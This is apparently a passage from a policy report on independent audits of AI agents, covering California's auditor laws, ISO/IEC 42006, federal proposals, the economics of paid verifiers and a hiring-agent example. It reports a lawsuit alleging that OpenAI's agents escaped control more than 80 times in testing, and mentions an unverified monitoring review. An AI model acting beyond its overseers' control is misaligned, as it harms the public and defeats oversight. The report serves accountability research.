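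This is the strongest audit duty in the table, but it would not apply to the employer that runs the hiring agent. A developer could also write a weak framework and pass the audit by following it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a person harmed by an agent cannot sue under it.

California's two laws regulate auditors but do not require companies to be audited. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organisations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). These organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

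An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards, according to a California Assembly analysis. In August, BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the removal of both the commission and the duty to write these standards. The final law asks the state to identify existing standards, few of which were written for AI agents.

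From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone conducting a covered audit to register. An early version would have barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could start work at the company a week after finishing the audit.

An executive order has since brought some deadlines forward. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that the state must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027, but gives two dates for the registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also called for advice on placing verifiers inside frontier companies. On 18 November, California published wider recommendations for new legislation, including safety standards and continuing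 oversight of developers, as Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

**ISO/IEC 42006** (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning their policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. The certificates usually last three years, with surveillance audits during that time. A certificate could show that the employer has a procedure for approving new tools, but not that the hiring agent follows it. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that the standard covers impartiality but does not address whether the auditor uses the same model as the audited system or whether someone could have altered the evidence.

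The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the widest support among frontier developers but is the least binding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR found no common standards for how evaluators work with the companies or what their reports include, so each company can agree those terms with its own evaluator.

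Congress may eventually require third-party safety reviews. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would mandate them. In late November, the federal audit proposals had not yet become law, according to Tam's *United States*. New York is instead trying public evaluation through a new centre at Binghamton University, which will test advanced systems and help the state review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

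### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents, in the most important enforcement action so far. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Neither claim rests on the audit rules above. Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up profits from the practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

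The complaint says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. If the figure is right, a state investigation obtained information that voluntary outside reviews had not. OpenAI replies that every major AI company faces the same challenge and that the suit singles it out. It also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

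The suit draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. That is a good use of published findings, but it may make companies more reluctant to publish voluntarily. Mandatory reporting would reduce this problem, because a company that stayed silent to avoid a lawsuit would be breaking the reporting law.

### The dispute over paid verifiers

Some policy researchers want governments to license private verifiers. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark argue that legislators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules. They propose that governments set the outcomes they want and that licensed private regulators compete to find the best ways of achieving them. The nonprofit Fathom proposes a voluntary version, in which certified developers would get partial protection from liability.

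Scholl replies in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that such a market would reward speed and low cost. He compares verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank could go to a more compliant competitor if one agency refused the top rating. The penalties came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Buyers of AI systems may not correct these incentives either, because some would see light oversight as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features.

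Supporters mainly answer that a verifier can lose its licence if its clients fail to meet the government's standards. Whether that is enough to deter lenient reports depends on the sums involved. Suppose a verifier earns $1 million a year from a client that would leave after a bad report, and a lenient report has a 5% chance of later bringing a penalty. The penalty must exceed $20 million to outweigh even one year's fee. According to Scholl, the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined $745,000, which would not outweigh the $1 million fee even if detection were certain. A licence that brings in $10 million a year from all clients could be worth more than $20 million, so the threat of losing it might work.

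But the government has to be willing to carry out that threat. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain. Regulators also have to see outcomes soon enough to judge the verifier. They could measure within months whether certified hiring agents find qualified people in different groups at similar rates. But if the harm is a rare disaster, a careless verifier might have a perfect record for years. Licensing is therefore more promising for common, measurable harms than for the catastrophic risks that prompted many of the proposals.

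Assigning verifiers at random would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. A regulator could keep some of that competition by giving more assignments, at fees fixed in advance, to verifiers that find more planted faults.

California's final law only partly follows the licensing model. It lets the state designate verifiers and withdraw the designation, but the state does not have to set the safety outcomes that the model depends on.

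### Someone the agent never contacted

Most audit rules concern the company, the auditor and the regulator. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini also recommend telling people when an algorithm is making decisions about them, giving those most likely to be harmed a role in audits, and creating ways to report harm.

Consider a qualified accountant in group B whom the hiring agent's search never returned. Because she does not know about the search and is missing from the agent's log, she would have difficulty at every stage:

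- **Starting an audit:** California lets her report a registered auditor's misconduct but not demand an audit. New York City's audit duty does not cover the scan of a CV bank. Under the EU AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the responsible authority, but she would need to discover those grounds first.
- **Contesting the result:** The EU Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The employer could argue that it never made a decision about her.
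- **Obtaining redress:** Even a sound audit would probably not show that she personally lost an interview.

The earlier example of 1,000 qualified people in each group shows why. The search found 400 people in group A and 300 in group B. If it had found 400 in each, and the later steps had worked as before, group B would have had 40 interviews instead of 30. The ten lost interviews are spread over the 700 people in group B whom the search missed, so each had about a 1.4% chance of having lost an interview. A court that asks whether a particular person among them would probably have been interviewed would have to say no, even though the group lost interviews.

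A collective remedy suits this kind of harm better. A union or professional association could plant matched profiles in a copy of the CV bank, with the bank's consent, and complain on behalf of everyone affected. The employer could then correct the search, repeat it for vacancies that are still open and invite the people it missed. The CV bank could help by recording each search, since only it knows which profiles the search passed over.

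### Evidence that audits change conduct

The clearest early evidence is Raji and Buolamwini's 2019 retest of face classifiers, in which the three companies named in the first audit had sharply reduced their errors. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because the first audit had not tested them, so nobody knows whether they had also improved. Any outsider with the same portraits could repeat that test, but outsiders usually cannot run an employer's hiring agent, and each employer configures its agent differently.

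In *AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed audits by academics, journalists, regulators, civil society groups, law firms and consultancies. They found that only some led to the accountability outcomes the auditors wanted. Many of the audits came from people with no power to require changes, so the finding does not show that audits are useless. It does suggest that a regulator should decide what consequences a bad result will have before it orders an audit.

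A legal duty to be audited may also have little effect if companies can decide that it does not apply to them. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents required by New York City's hiring law. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Because the law gives employers so much discretion over whether their software is covered, the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken it.

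Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, thinks outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) also reports that her organisation worries industry proposals focus on catastrophic risks and may miss civil rights harms.

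Her own earlier work supports the point about other tools. In 2019, she and other researchers showed that Facebook's advert delivery system could produce biased outcomes even when the advertiser had not asked for them. In 2022, Meta settled a housing discrimination case with the US Justice Department and agreed to build a system to reduce such bias, with an independent reviewer to check its progress. The government had conducted its own investigation, so the settlement was not due to the research alone. But the settlement, unlike the research, legally required Meta to act and to have its progress reviewed.

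There is even less evidence about agents. For example, METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes that OpenAI says it made after their monitoring review. Regulators could learn more by introducing audits in stages. A city could first require audits for a randomly chosen half of the employers that use hiring agents. After a year, it could measure how well every employer's search finds qualified people in each demographic group, and then require audits for the rest.
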